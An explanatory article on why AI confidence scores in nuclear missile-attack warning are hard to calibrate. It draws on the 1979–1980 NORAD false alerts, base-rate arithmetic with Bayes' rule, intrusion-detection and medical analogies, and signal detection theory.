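# AI confidence calibration in early warning of rare attacks

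## How missile-attack warning works and how often it has been wrong

Missile-attack warning systems are networks of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detect ballistic missiles in flight to warn a government of an attack before the warheads land. The United States has operated one since about 1960, and the Soviet Union built its own, which Russia inherited. No nuclear attack has occurred since these systems were built, so every alarm of one has been false. Those alarms were set off by benign events, meaning anything the system examines that is not an attack, such as a space launch, a missile test, a fire, sunlight reflected off clouds or a hardware fault.

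The Pentagon now wants to use artificial intelligence in this chain and to attach a confidence score to its warnings. Such a score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that one in ten of the warnings scored at 10% turns out to be real, and likewise for other scores. Checking calibration requires past cases both with and without an attack, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack. There are records of false warnings, and the American one is unusually detailed for the years around 1980, when a run of false alerts led to a Senate inquiry and, decades later, to the release of White House and Pentagon papers.

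### Satellites and radars

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), the report of an inquiry run by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, describes a warning chain that begins with infrared satellites. The satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and the system compares its infrared signature with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. A few minutes later, ground radars begin tracking the object itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System radars scanned for intercontinental missiles coming over the Arctic, while the Pave Paws radars on the American coasts scanned for missiles fired by submarines.

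The United States wanted both infrared and radar detection because they respond to different physics. Sunlight or a fire may look like a rocket plume in infrared, but there is no object for radar to track. Space junk may look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor to show up in infrared. Requiring both detections, which the military calls "dual phenomenology", takes time. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, estimated that the second detection would come between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. For an intercontinental missile that flies for about half an hour, that leaves at least twenty minutes. A missile from a submarine 1,000 miles offshore arrives in about twelve minutes, which leaves between 2.5 and 6.5 minutes for everything else, including the president's decision.

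From the start, the procedure included a confidence rating, given in words rather than numbers. The commander of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that ran the central warning post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, reported a threat with either "high" or "low" confidence. In Marsh's account, high confidence required confirmation from more than one family of sensors. The rule may have been looser in a crisis. *Appendix and Supplement to Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes the nuclear-command scholar Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave intelligence about the enemy's intentions the same weight as satellites and radars, and that any two of the three justified high confidence. If so, a false alarm from one sensor could have been enough for high confidence when officials already expected an attack.

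### Three conferences

Four command posts monitored the incoming data: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska (which controlled the bombers), the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup centre in Maryland. When something ambiguous appeared, they began a series of telephone conferences, each with more senior people than the last.

A missile display conference connected the duty officers at the four posts. It ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which added officers as senior as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and began steps to protect the forces, such as readying aircraft for take-off. The last stage was the missile attack conference, with the president on the line.

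Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979, and another 78 that the posts called to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980. Nobody had convened a missile attack conference by then, and more than thirty years later Barrett and colleagues still knew of none in the United States.

The four threat assessment conferences had little in common. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon detected a spent rocket body about to fall out of low orbit and falsely reported a launch and an impact point. The Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, at four in the morning. Odom (1979) recorded in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that one of three west-coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile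 that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The duty officer considered bringing in the defense secretary but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing.

Odom's memorandum also shows how ambiguous the word "confidence" was. He listened to NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence, and Odom noted that the report was accurate because the radar was tracking a decaying space object. An officer can be rightly sure that the equipment works and is tracking a real object, yet know very little about whether that object is a missile.

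On 9 November 1979, NORAD's warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack because simulation software being used to test its computers had entered the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, reports that ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the funding.

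The Soviet navy prompted the conference of 15 March 1980 by firing four real missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. One produced an odd "threat fan", the area where the missile might land. Odom (1980) told the national security adviser in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A faulty computer chip triggered the fourth conference, on 3 June 1980.

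### The failed chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 that morning, Washington time, the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, puts the count at 200 soon afterwards. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody could see any missiles. Within two minutes of the first display, they still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. They took this precaution even on data they knew to be ambiguous, because aircraft on the ground might have only minutes to escape.

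The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false display, the screen filled again with 2,020 missiles that the northern radars had supposedly detected. After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's screen, which had been blank, showed 200 missiles. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and shortly afterwards the screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had apparently already landed.

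By then every command post thought the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give the officers' reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and the posts' displays showed different attacks. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident by telling everyone at once that there was no threat. But moving to the higher conference automatically led an airborne command post in the Pacific to prepare for take-off, and it took off after NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display.

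NORAD's engineers installed a software trap to catch the error if it recurred and ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On the afternoon of 6 June the error came back, the trap failed to stop it, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended seventeen minutes after it began. Brown's memorandum also mentions a six-second episode on 28 May that prompted a technical investigation but no alert.

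Investigators traced the false warnings to a 46-cent integrated circuit in a device that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for other command posts. To show that the lines were open, NORAD sent these messages continuously, in the same format as in a real attack but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it was unaffected, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

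In response, NORAD gave the test message its own format, added a check that each outgoing message matched its input, and installed a display of outgoing traffic. The bomber command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. The NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) also lists a change under which the bombers would wait until either NORAD had reported sufficient confidence in the system or the sensors' own data had arrived.

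One contractor concluded that the chip was responsible, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Whatever the exact mechanism, the error arose after the sensor and analysis stages. Measuring the reliability of either stage would not have revealed it, and testing an AI component alone would miss this kind of error too.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war and that the system as a whole had worked, because people had caught the machine's mistake. The National Security Archive contrasts this with the view of Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied these incidents. Sagan argued that the same faults could have had far worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The record can't settle that disagreement because it contains only the false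 alarms that happened, under the conditions at the time.

### What to count as a false alarm

Marsh obtained NORAD's figures for seven years.

| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
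| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The table shows that two seemingly conflicting counts of missile display conferences agree. Barrett and colleagues give 43 to 255 a year for 1977–1983, while the Senate gives 1,544 for 1979 alone. The lower figures leave out routine conferences, which accounts for the difference of a factor of about twenty. They are the lowest and highest values in the table's column for conferences on possible threats, the only ones Marsh called missile display conferences. The Senate's figure for that kind in 1979 is 78, which falls within the range.

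Neither column is an exact count of events in the sky. Routine conferences include some that NORAD called because it was moving or reconfiguring a sensor. Computer and communications errors, which NORAD's spokesmen put at two or three a year, were not recorded before June 1980. Marsh attributes the rise in the figures to more sensitive sensors that needed calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and the Joint Chiefs' decision to revise the criteria for calling a conference. The 1979 total of 1,622 is best read as a rough measure of how many benign events came to people's attention in a year.

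The number of false alarms depends on which stage of the warning process counts as an alarm. Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, whose simulation of accidental war Marsh criticises, counted every conference on a possible threat. Marsh counted only displays that showed missiles on course for defended territory, and matched these to the six threat assessment conferences. For 1979, the first definition gives 78 false alarms and the second gives 2. The same ambiguity affects claims that false alarms stopped. In 1985, Marsh wrote that none had occurred since 1980, while GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, testified that the system was still reporting false events.

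Once the stage is fixed, a warning can turn out in four ways:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Hit | Miss |
| Benign event | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign events that do. A detector sensitive enough to catch every launch will also react to more things that are not launches, and Hart and Goldwater call the balance between the two rates "a continuing problem". Both rates depend on what counts as an alarm and what counts as an event. If the alarm is a threat assessment conference and the benign events are all the display conferences in Marsh's table, the false-positive rate for the whole organisation, including its people, is 6 out of 18,795, or about 3 in 10,000. The matching hit rate cannot be calculated because there were no attacks.

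### Detecting a launch and recognising an attack

The missing hit rate matters less for detecting launches than for some other parts of the job, because missile tests and space launches provide a steady supply of real examples. Marsh reports that even when NORAD knew from intelligence that a Soviet test was coming, its system treated the test as a regular launch and calculated an impact point, and the staff used it to test their equipment. Analysts can check how often a satellite misses a launch by comparing its reports with launches known from other sources.

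Judging that a launch is an attack is different, because there are no real examples of a nuclear attack on North America. Much of the judgement is physics, though. A ballistic missile's path follows from its speed and direction, so a system that has learned to track test missiles can also work out when one is heading for Oregon. This is why a mass attack would be fairly easy to recognise. Marsh thought the difficult case was a single missile, above all one from the ocean. The Kuril launches show why, since the satellites and radars correctly detected real missiles but the estimate of where one of them might land was wrong. An attacker would also have reasons to depart from the pattern of a test, for example by firing on a low trajectory, which in Marsh's analysis delays the second detection.

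Designers of warning systems use simulated attacks in place of real ones, like the simulation that appeared by mistake on the live display in November 1979. A detector trained on simulations learns what its designers think an attack would look like. If a real attack looked different, the result would be distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built or tuned on and the data it receives in use.

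Distribution shift in harmless signals has already caused false alarms. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the moon. The Soviet satellite alarm of 26 September 1983 came from sunlight on high cloud. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the sun, satellite and missile fields may not have lined up that way before in the system's short working life. The moon and sun were familiar objects, but the designers had not seen how they would look to those sensors from those positions.

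### Where AI is entering

An obvious use for machine learning is to remove false missile tracks close to the sensors, before an operator sees them. Marsh described the need in 1985, explaining that if a satellite and a radar place the same launch at slightly different points, the screen may show two launches, and that four or five missiles surrounded by debris can look like thirty. An officer can question a false track that a machine-learning filter lets through, but not a real one that it deletes, because the deleted track never appears on the screen.

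The Pentagon is also seeking a more ambitious system, the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, according to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, had a request for the project open to companies until 24 September 2026. The system would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of threats. It concerns space and missile threats in general, not nuclear attack specifically. But it would combine different sources into a judgement, as the officers in the display conferences did, and intelligence reports would now go into the same calculation as the radar tracks.

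The request asks for software that produces "actionable, confidence-scored alerts", which may go to an analyst, a person who only supervises, or an automated process. For a human reader, the score would serve the same purpose as NORAD's "high" and "low" confidence ratings, which were at least based on a rule about two families of sensors. An automated process would need a threshold score at which to act.

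Peck quotes several performance targets. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two, and handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. Contractors should also show "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems in detecting and characterising events. None of these targets covers how often an alert with a given score should be correct.

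## Base rates: what an alarm means when attacks almost never happen

The share of alerts that turn out to be real depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the events the detector examines. The base rate is also called the prior because it applies before anyone looks at the evidence. For nuclear attack, it is probably so low that a detector that mistook only one benign event in a million for an attack could still raise more false alarms than real ones.

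### Bayes' rule in odds form

Engineers who test a detector measure its hit rate, the probability of an alarm if there is an attack. An officer who hears the alarm needs to know the probability of an attack given the alarm. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, and Bayes' rule shows how to calculate it.

There are two ways to work out the probability that an event is an attack and also sets off the alarm. One is P(attack) × P(alarm | attack), where the vertical bar means "given". The other is P(alarm) × P(attack | alarm). The two products are equal, so:

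P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

The same equation holds for benign events, with "benign" in place of "attack". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(alarm), which is hard to know directly, and leaves:

P(attack | alarm) / P(benign | alarm) = [P(attack) / P(benign)] × [P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | benign)]

The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of an attack after the alarm. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds. The last is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the alarm is under attack than without one. For a detector that either sounds or stays silent, it equals the hit rate divided by the false-positive rate. In words:

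posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended this form to readers of medical studies as the simpler one, since all the evidence enters as a single multiplier. To turn odds into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 90%. Doing this for an alarm gives the usual formula for positive predictive value, where b is the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-positive rate:

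positive predictive value = b × h / [b × h + (1 − b) × f]

Breast-cancer screening is the standard illustration. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* uses a version in which 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram detects 90% of cancers but also flags 9% of healthy women. The prior odds of cancer are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio of a positive test is 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. Counting people gives the same answer, because of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive and so do about 89 of the 990 without it, which means that 9 of about 98 women who test positive have cancer.

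### One attack in a thousand years

Suppose a nuclear attack happens once in 1,000 years and the warning system examines 1,622 events a year, the American total for 1979. Then one event in 1,622,000 is an attack, a base rate of about 6 in 10 million.

For an alarm to be 90% likely to be real, the posterior odds of an attack must be 9 to 1. Since the prior odds are about 1 to 1,622,000, the likelihood ratio must be 9 × 1,622,000, or about 15 million. A detector that catches every attack therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 15 million. At 1,622 events a year, that allows one false alarm in about 9,000 years.

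The thousand-year figure is only an assumption, so here is the same calculation with attacks ten times more and ten times less frequent:

| Assumed attack rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false-positive rate, with a perfect hit rate | One false alarm in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 years | 1.5 million | 7 in 10 million | 900 years |
| One in 1,000 years | 15 million | 7 in 100 million | 9,000 years |
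| One in 10,000 years | 150 million | 7 in a billion | 90,000 years |

A quicker way to calculate the last column doesn't use the number of events examined. If 90% of alarms are real, there are nine real alarms for every false one. If attacks come once in 1,000 years and each sets off the alarm, nine real alarms take 9,000 years, so the system can raise only one false alarm in that time.

The count of events behind a false-positive rate is largely arbitrary. Someone who counts only the 78 conferences that the command posts called in 1979 to evaluate possible threats gets a base rate of 1 in 78,000 and a permitted false-positive rate of about 1.4 in a million. That rate is twenty times higher than 7 in 100 million, but with only 78 events a year it still allows just one false alarm in 9,000 years. An AI system that scores a million satellite detections a day would need a false-positive rate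 of about 3 in 10 trillion to meet the same standard. The number of false alarms per year is therefore easier to interpret than a false-positive rate, which is meaningless unless its author says what was counted as an event. The calculation treats each attack as one case, however many missiles it involves.

A lower hit rate makes the requirement stricter, though not by much. If the detector misses half of all attacks, it can raise only one false alarm in 18,000 years. The choice of 90% matters more. If an alarm needs to be only 50% likely to be real, the detector can raise one false alarm in 1,000 years, and if 10% is enough, one in about 110 years. The right percentage depends on what people do when the alarm sounds and on how much harm false alarms and missed attacks cause.

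The historical record falls far short of all these figures. NORAD's figures for 1977–1983 include six threat assessment conferences, nearly one a year. If we generously assume that every real attack would also have led to a conference, then with one attack in 1,000 years, about one conference in 860 would have been prompted by a real attack. The conferences did filter the evidence a great deal, since their false-positive rate of about 3 in 10,000 would give a likelihood ratio of about 3,000. But for 90% of conferences to be prompted by real attacks, false ones would have had to be about 7,700 times rarer.

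This applies to the combined evidence behind an alarm. An AI component used as one check among several would have to supply only part of the 15 million, while one that sends alerts straight to an automated process would have to supply nearly all of it.

### The same problem in psychology and computer security

Psychologists wrote about this problem with diagnostic tests in the 1950s. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) extended the argument to psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. According to a later study, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, the two had noticed that colleagues confused a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. If most patients with a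 disorder showed the sign, clinicians assumed that most people with the sign had the disorder.

Meehl and Rosen proposed that a diagnostic device is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most devices because base rates were "virtually never reported".

Their standard is severe when applied to missile warning. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 1,621,999 events out of 1,622,000, an accuracy of 99.99994%. Compared with this silent detector, a working one gains a correct decision with each real alarm and loses one with each false alarm. It is therefore more accurate only if its real alarms outnumber its false ones, which means a positive predictive value above 50%. Few people would apply this standard as it stands, because it treats a missed nuclear attack as no worse than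 a false alarm. But it shows that accuracy is a useless measure for a warning system, since a detector that never raises an alarm scores almost perfectly.

The confusion that Meehl and Rosen noticed persists. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* reports that many surgeons neglected base rates, to varying degrees, when they interpreted clinical scenarios. In one scenario, a patient had a 5% chance of a broken wrist bone before a scan that detects 85% of such fractures and wrongly flags 25% of unbroken wrists. A positive result raised the chance to only about 15%.

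Computer security is a closer comparison to missile warning because security software watches a continuous stream of mostly harmless events. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a hypothetical small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. The site has two attempted break-ins a day, and each leaves traces in ten records. That makes 20 suspicious records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

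Axelsson then calculated the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, for different detectors. With a perfect hit rate and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it is about 66%. Cutting the hit rate to 70% lowers it only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even if the detector catches every attack. A detector's usefulness therefore depends mostly on how rarely it flags harmless activity. Because almost all events are harmless, one that sets off no alarm is almost certainly harmless, even if the detector is poor.

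Axelsson compared the required false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of intrusion detectors. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only about one in ten to one in a thousand of their alarms would have been real. Anomaly detectors, which flag anything unusual, did worst. Some detectors that searched for the signatures of known attacks came close to the requirement.

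Axelsson doubted that those better results would hold up in the field. In the largest evaluation, run for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hit rates fell sharply when the detectors were tested on new kinds of attack, but false-positive rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but left the harmless background traffic much the same, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless activity. Unfamiliar but harmless events set off the moonrise alarm of 1960 and the sunlight alarm of 1983.

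The argument's weak point, as Axelsson acknowledged, is that its base rate is a guess. Nobody had good figures for attempted break-ins, and Axelsson chose ten records as the unit partly for convenience. Still, the site in the example has two real attacks a day, so its security officer could learn the true base rate within weeks and adjust. In the running example, a missile-warning system has a base rate about thirty times lower, and its officers would expect to wait a thousand years for their first real attack.

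*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later response to the same problem, proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector pointless. Waiting allows more evidence to build up, but in missile warning there are only minutes to wait.

### How well anyone knows the base rate

One objection to the running example is that nobody knows how often nuclear attacks occur. For *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) searched the literature and found only about ten studies that tried to model or quantify the probability, several of them limited to particular routes to war. They described 14 routes and collected 60 historical incidents, but did not estimate the probability because doing so would have taken "considerable guesswork". An estimate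 based on near misses requires a judgement of how near each one was, and experts disagree about that. Baum and colleagues cite one group who think that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, and another author who thinks that none has come close since 1945.

Martin Hellman estimated that nuclear deterrence between the United States and Russia fails, for any reason, at a rate of around 1% a year. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled the rate of only one kind of failure, in which one of the two countries mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response.

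Their model treats false alarms as random events that arrive at the rates NORAD recorded in 1977–1983. It multiplies those rates by the probability that an alarm escalates to a missile attack conference and that leaders respond by launching. Since most of these probabilities are uncertain, the model draws each from a range and repeats the calculation 10,000 times. In one version, leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm times, and in the other they would believe one only in a crisis.

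The table shows the results and the number of false alarms a 90% reliable warning system could raise at each rate of real attacks.

| Estimate | Probability per year | One false alarm allowed in |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, all causes | about 1% | 900 years |
| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible in calm or crisis: median | 0.9% | 1,000 years |
| The same, 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 45,000 to 130 years |
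| Barrett and colleagues, launch possible only in a crisis: median | 0.3% | 3,000 years |
| The same, 90% range | 0.001% to 5% | 900,000 to 180 years |

The figures from Barrett and colleagues are not quite the base rate that a warning system needs. They are too low because they leave out deliberate attacks, and they include mistaken launches by either side, although only the Russian ones would appear on American sensors as a surprise attack. A Russian launch in response to a false alarm would be a real attack by the time it reached American radars, so the base rate on one side depends partly on the false-positive rate on the other.

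Many of the model's inputs come from very little data. To estimate how likely a leader is to launch in calm times, the three researchers had one case, the Norwegian research rocket of 1995, which apparently looked like a submarine-launched missile on Russian radar. Russia did not launch. From that single case, their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases for a crisis, so they gave every probability from 0 to 1 equal weight, which averages one half. They acknowledge that such choices probably overestimate some of the risks, while leaving some failures out of the model would lower the total estimate.

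Decades without a nuclear war put some upper limit on the base rate. If the annual probability is u, the probability of 37 quiet years is (1 − u)^37. That falls below 5% once u exceeds about 8%, so Barrett and colleagues say one could reject estimates above 8% with 95% confidence. But the quiet years do little to distinguish between lower estimates. At one attack in 100 years, the probability of 37 quiet years is 69%, and at one in 10,000 years it is 99.6%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4, so the record is weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one.

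Someone who finds two attack rates equally plausible should use their average. If the rates are one attack in 100 years and one in 10,000, the probability of an attack next year is about 0.5%, or one in 200, and almost all of that comes from the higher rate. At 90% reliability, this allows one false alarm in about 1,800 years, which is a looser requirement than the middle of the range, one attack in 1,000 years, would suggest.

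Even so, under every estimate of the base rate, the recorded false alarms were too frequent for an alarm to be 90% likely real. The estimates differ only on how many times too frequent they were. At 8% a year, the highest rate that survives the test, false alarms could come only once in about 110 years. The threat assessment conferences of 1977–1983 came nearly once a year, so with attacks at 8% a year, fewer than one in ten would have been called for a real attack. NORAD has released no figures since the mid-1980s, and today's system may do much better.

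### When a crisis raises the odds

A better objection is that the base rate changes over time. Baum and colleagues note that the Cleveland Indians had won the World Series twice in 114 years, or 1.8% a year, but in early 2018 bookmakers gave them a 17% chance because the team was good that year. Likewise, an alarm during a confrontation between nuclear powers is more credible than the same alarm in a quiet week.

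NORAD's procedure, as Blair described it, accounted for this crudely by giving strategic intelligence the same weight as the satellites or the radars. Barrett and colleagues liken the intelligence to a Bayesian prior. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, equal weight would make sense only if a crisis multiplied the odds of an attack by as much as a detection does, and there's no particular reason to expect that.

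Blair reported that in a crisis, one positive sign of attack was enough for a high-confidence warning. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD worried about saboteurs and would have treated an unexplained sensor outage as such a sign. Political tension and a broken sensor could therefore have produced a high-confidence warning when no instrument had detected a missile. An outage is good evidence of an attack only if sensors rarely fail for ordinary reasons.

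Barrett and colleagues model the yearly probability of a US–Russian crisis as most likely 2% and at most 6%. The 2% comes from counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only one in fifty years, and the 6% from counting three. They assume a crisis lasts between 13 days, the length of the most tense period in 1962, and 30 days, the time American forces stayed on raised alert. On average, that comes to about fourteen hours of crisis a year.

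A second type of false alarm becomes dangerous during a crisis. In calm times, the model includes low-level alarms that lead to a missile display conference only if a second sensor confirms them. In a crisis, it also includes any that the staff cannot explain before leaders must decide. The model's most likely value for the average time to explain an alarm is 3.5 minutes. American leaders who act on one type of sensor have about 20 minutes to respond to an apparent intercontinental missile, and only about 0.3% of false alarms would remain unexplained that long. They have about 3 minutes to respond to an apparent submarine-launched missile, and about 40% of false alarms would remain unexplained that long. For Russian leaders facing an apparent submarine-launched missile, the most likely decision time in the model is effectively zero.

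The average annual risk is 2% in the version where leaders might launch at any time and 1% in the version where they would launch only in a crisis. So about half the risk falls within those fourteen hours of crisis, which makes an hour of crisis several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. The same figures imply that about one crisis in three would end in a mistaken launch. That seems high, and it results largely from weighting every launch probability from 0 to 1 equally. A large increase in risk during a crisis is still plausible.

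Suppose, more cautiously, that a crisis makes an attack a hundred times more likely. In the running example, the rate rises from one attack in 1,000 years to one in ten years of crisis. The likelihood ratio needed for an alarm to be 90% likely to be real falls from 15 million to about 150,000, and the permitted false-positive rate rises to about 7 in a million. That is one false alarm in 90 years of crisis, or roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of one during a three-week crisis. If false threat assessment conferences occurred at their 1977–1983 rate, the chance of one in those three weeks would be about 1 in 20. Any conference called during the crisis would have about a 10% chance of being a response to a real attack, compared with about 0.1% in calm times.

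This relief assumes that the false-positive rate stays the same when tension rises, and there are reasons to think it would not. *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes two ways of preparing to fire before enemy missiles land. Under "launch under attack", leaders wait for independent types of sensor to agree. Under "launch on warning", they act on less evidence, which gains time but lets more false alarms through. The 2013 model assumes that both countries switch to launch on warning in a crisis. If so, the prior rises a hundredfold just as the system loses the likelihood ratio of its second sensor. If that sensor would have screened out more than 99 in 100 of the remaining false alarms, dropping it lowers the odds that an alarm is real by more than the crisis prior raises them.

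A false alarm also does more harm in a crisis because people are more willing to act on it. In calm times, officers tend to look for an innocent explanation, as they did in June 1980. Barrett argues that leaders in a crisis may be more inclined, psychologically and strategically, to launch when a warning seems credible. The damage from false alarms depends on how many there are and how likely leaders are to believe each one. When the prior probability of an attack rises, a Bayesian calculation properly makes both real and false alarms more believable.

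The judgement that there is a crisis can also be wrong, or only one side may have made it. Barrett's example is Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike. This raised their prior for an attack, while NATO did not think it was in a crisis. Soviet leaders would have judged any satellite alarm in those days using a prior that was too high, and a better satellite would not have corrected it.

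The Pentagon's planned fusion software would already factor intelligence into its confidence scores, so an officer could count the same information twice. The software might raise the odds of an attack a hundredfold because of a crisis, and the officer, who also knows about the crisis, might then do the same. An alarm as strong as a threat assessment conference of 1977–1983 would then seem about 92% likely to be real, when the figure in such a crisis should be about 10%. To avoid this, the officer would need to know which base rate the software had assumed, or to receive the likelihood ratio separately from the prior.

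## Thresholds: how sure to be before each kind of response

A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold score above which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms. The choice depends on the detector's discrimination, which is how well its scores separate attacks from benign events, and on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack.

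Signal detection theory separates these two things. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists adopted it to study how people notice faint sights and sounds. Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1974), first published in 1966, is an influential textbook on the theory.

### Two overlapping sets of scores

Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain the theory with a simplified example about glaucoma, a disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and eyes with glaucoma from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 must have glaucoma, but one with a reading of 25 could be healthy or diseased.

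Suppose a doctor diagnoses glaucoma when a reading is 30 or above. Lowering that threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate. In this example, a reading of exactly 30 is about twice as common among diseased eyes as among healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 2. At 20, the likelihood ratio is about one half.

Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out the standard model, in which the scores for each kind of event follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and the two curves have the same width. The measure of discrimination is then d′, pronounced "d prime":

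d′ = (average attack score − average benign score) / standard deviation

Researchers can calculate d′ from a detector's two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations from the average, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. In Landy's example, an observer detects 47 of 60 signals and wrongly reports one in 21 of 60 trials that had none. The hit rate is 78% and the false-positive rate is 35%, so d′ is about 1.17.

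Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign event. If attack scores and benign scores follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

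### How good the detector would have to be

In the running example of one attack in 1,000 years, a detector that catches 90% of attacks can have a false-positive rate of at most about 6 in 100 million if 90% of its alarms must be real. If benign scores follow a bell curve, the threshold has to be 5.29 standard deviations above their average. For 90% of attacks to exceed that threshold, the average attack has to score 1.28 standard deviations above it. The detector therefore needs a d′ of about 6.6, or an AUROC of about 0.999998.

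For comparison, Swets and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.81 for general radiologists reading mammograms, which rose to 0.87 with the aid of a statistical rule. Two blood tests for HIV reached 0.97.

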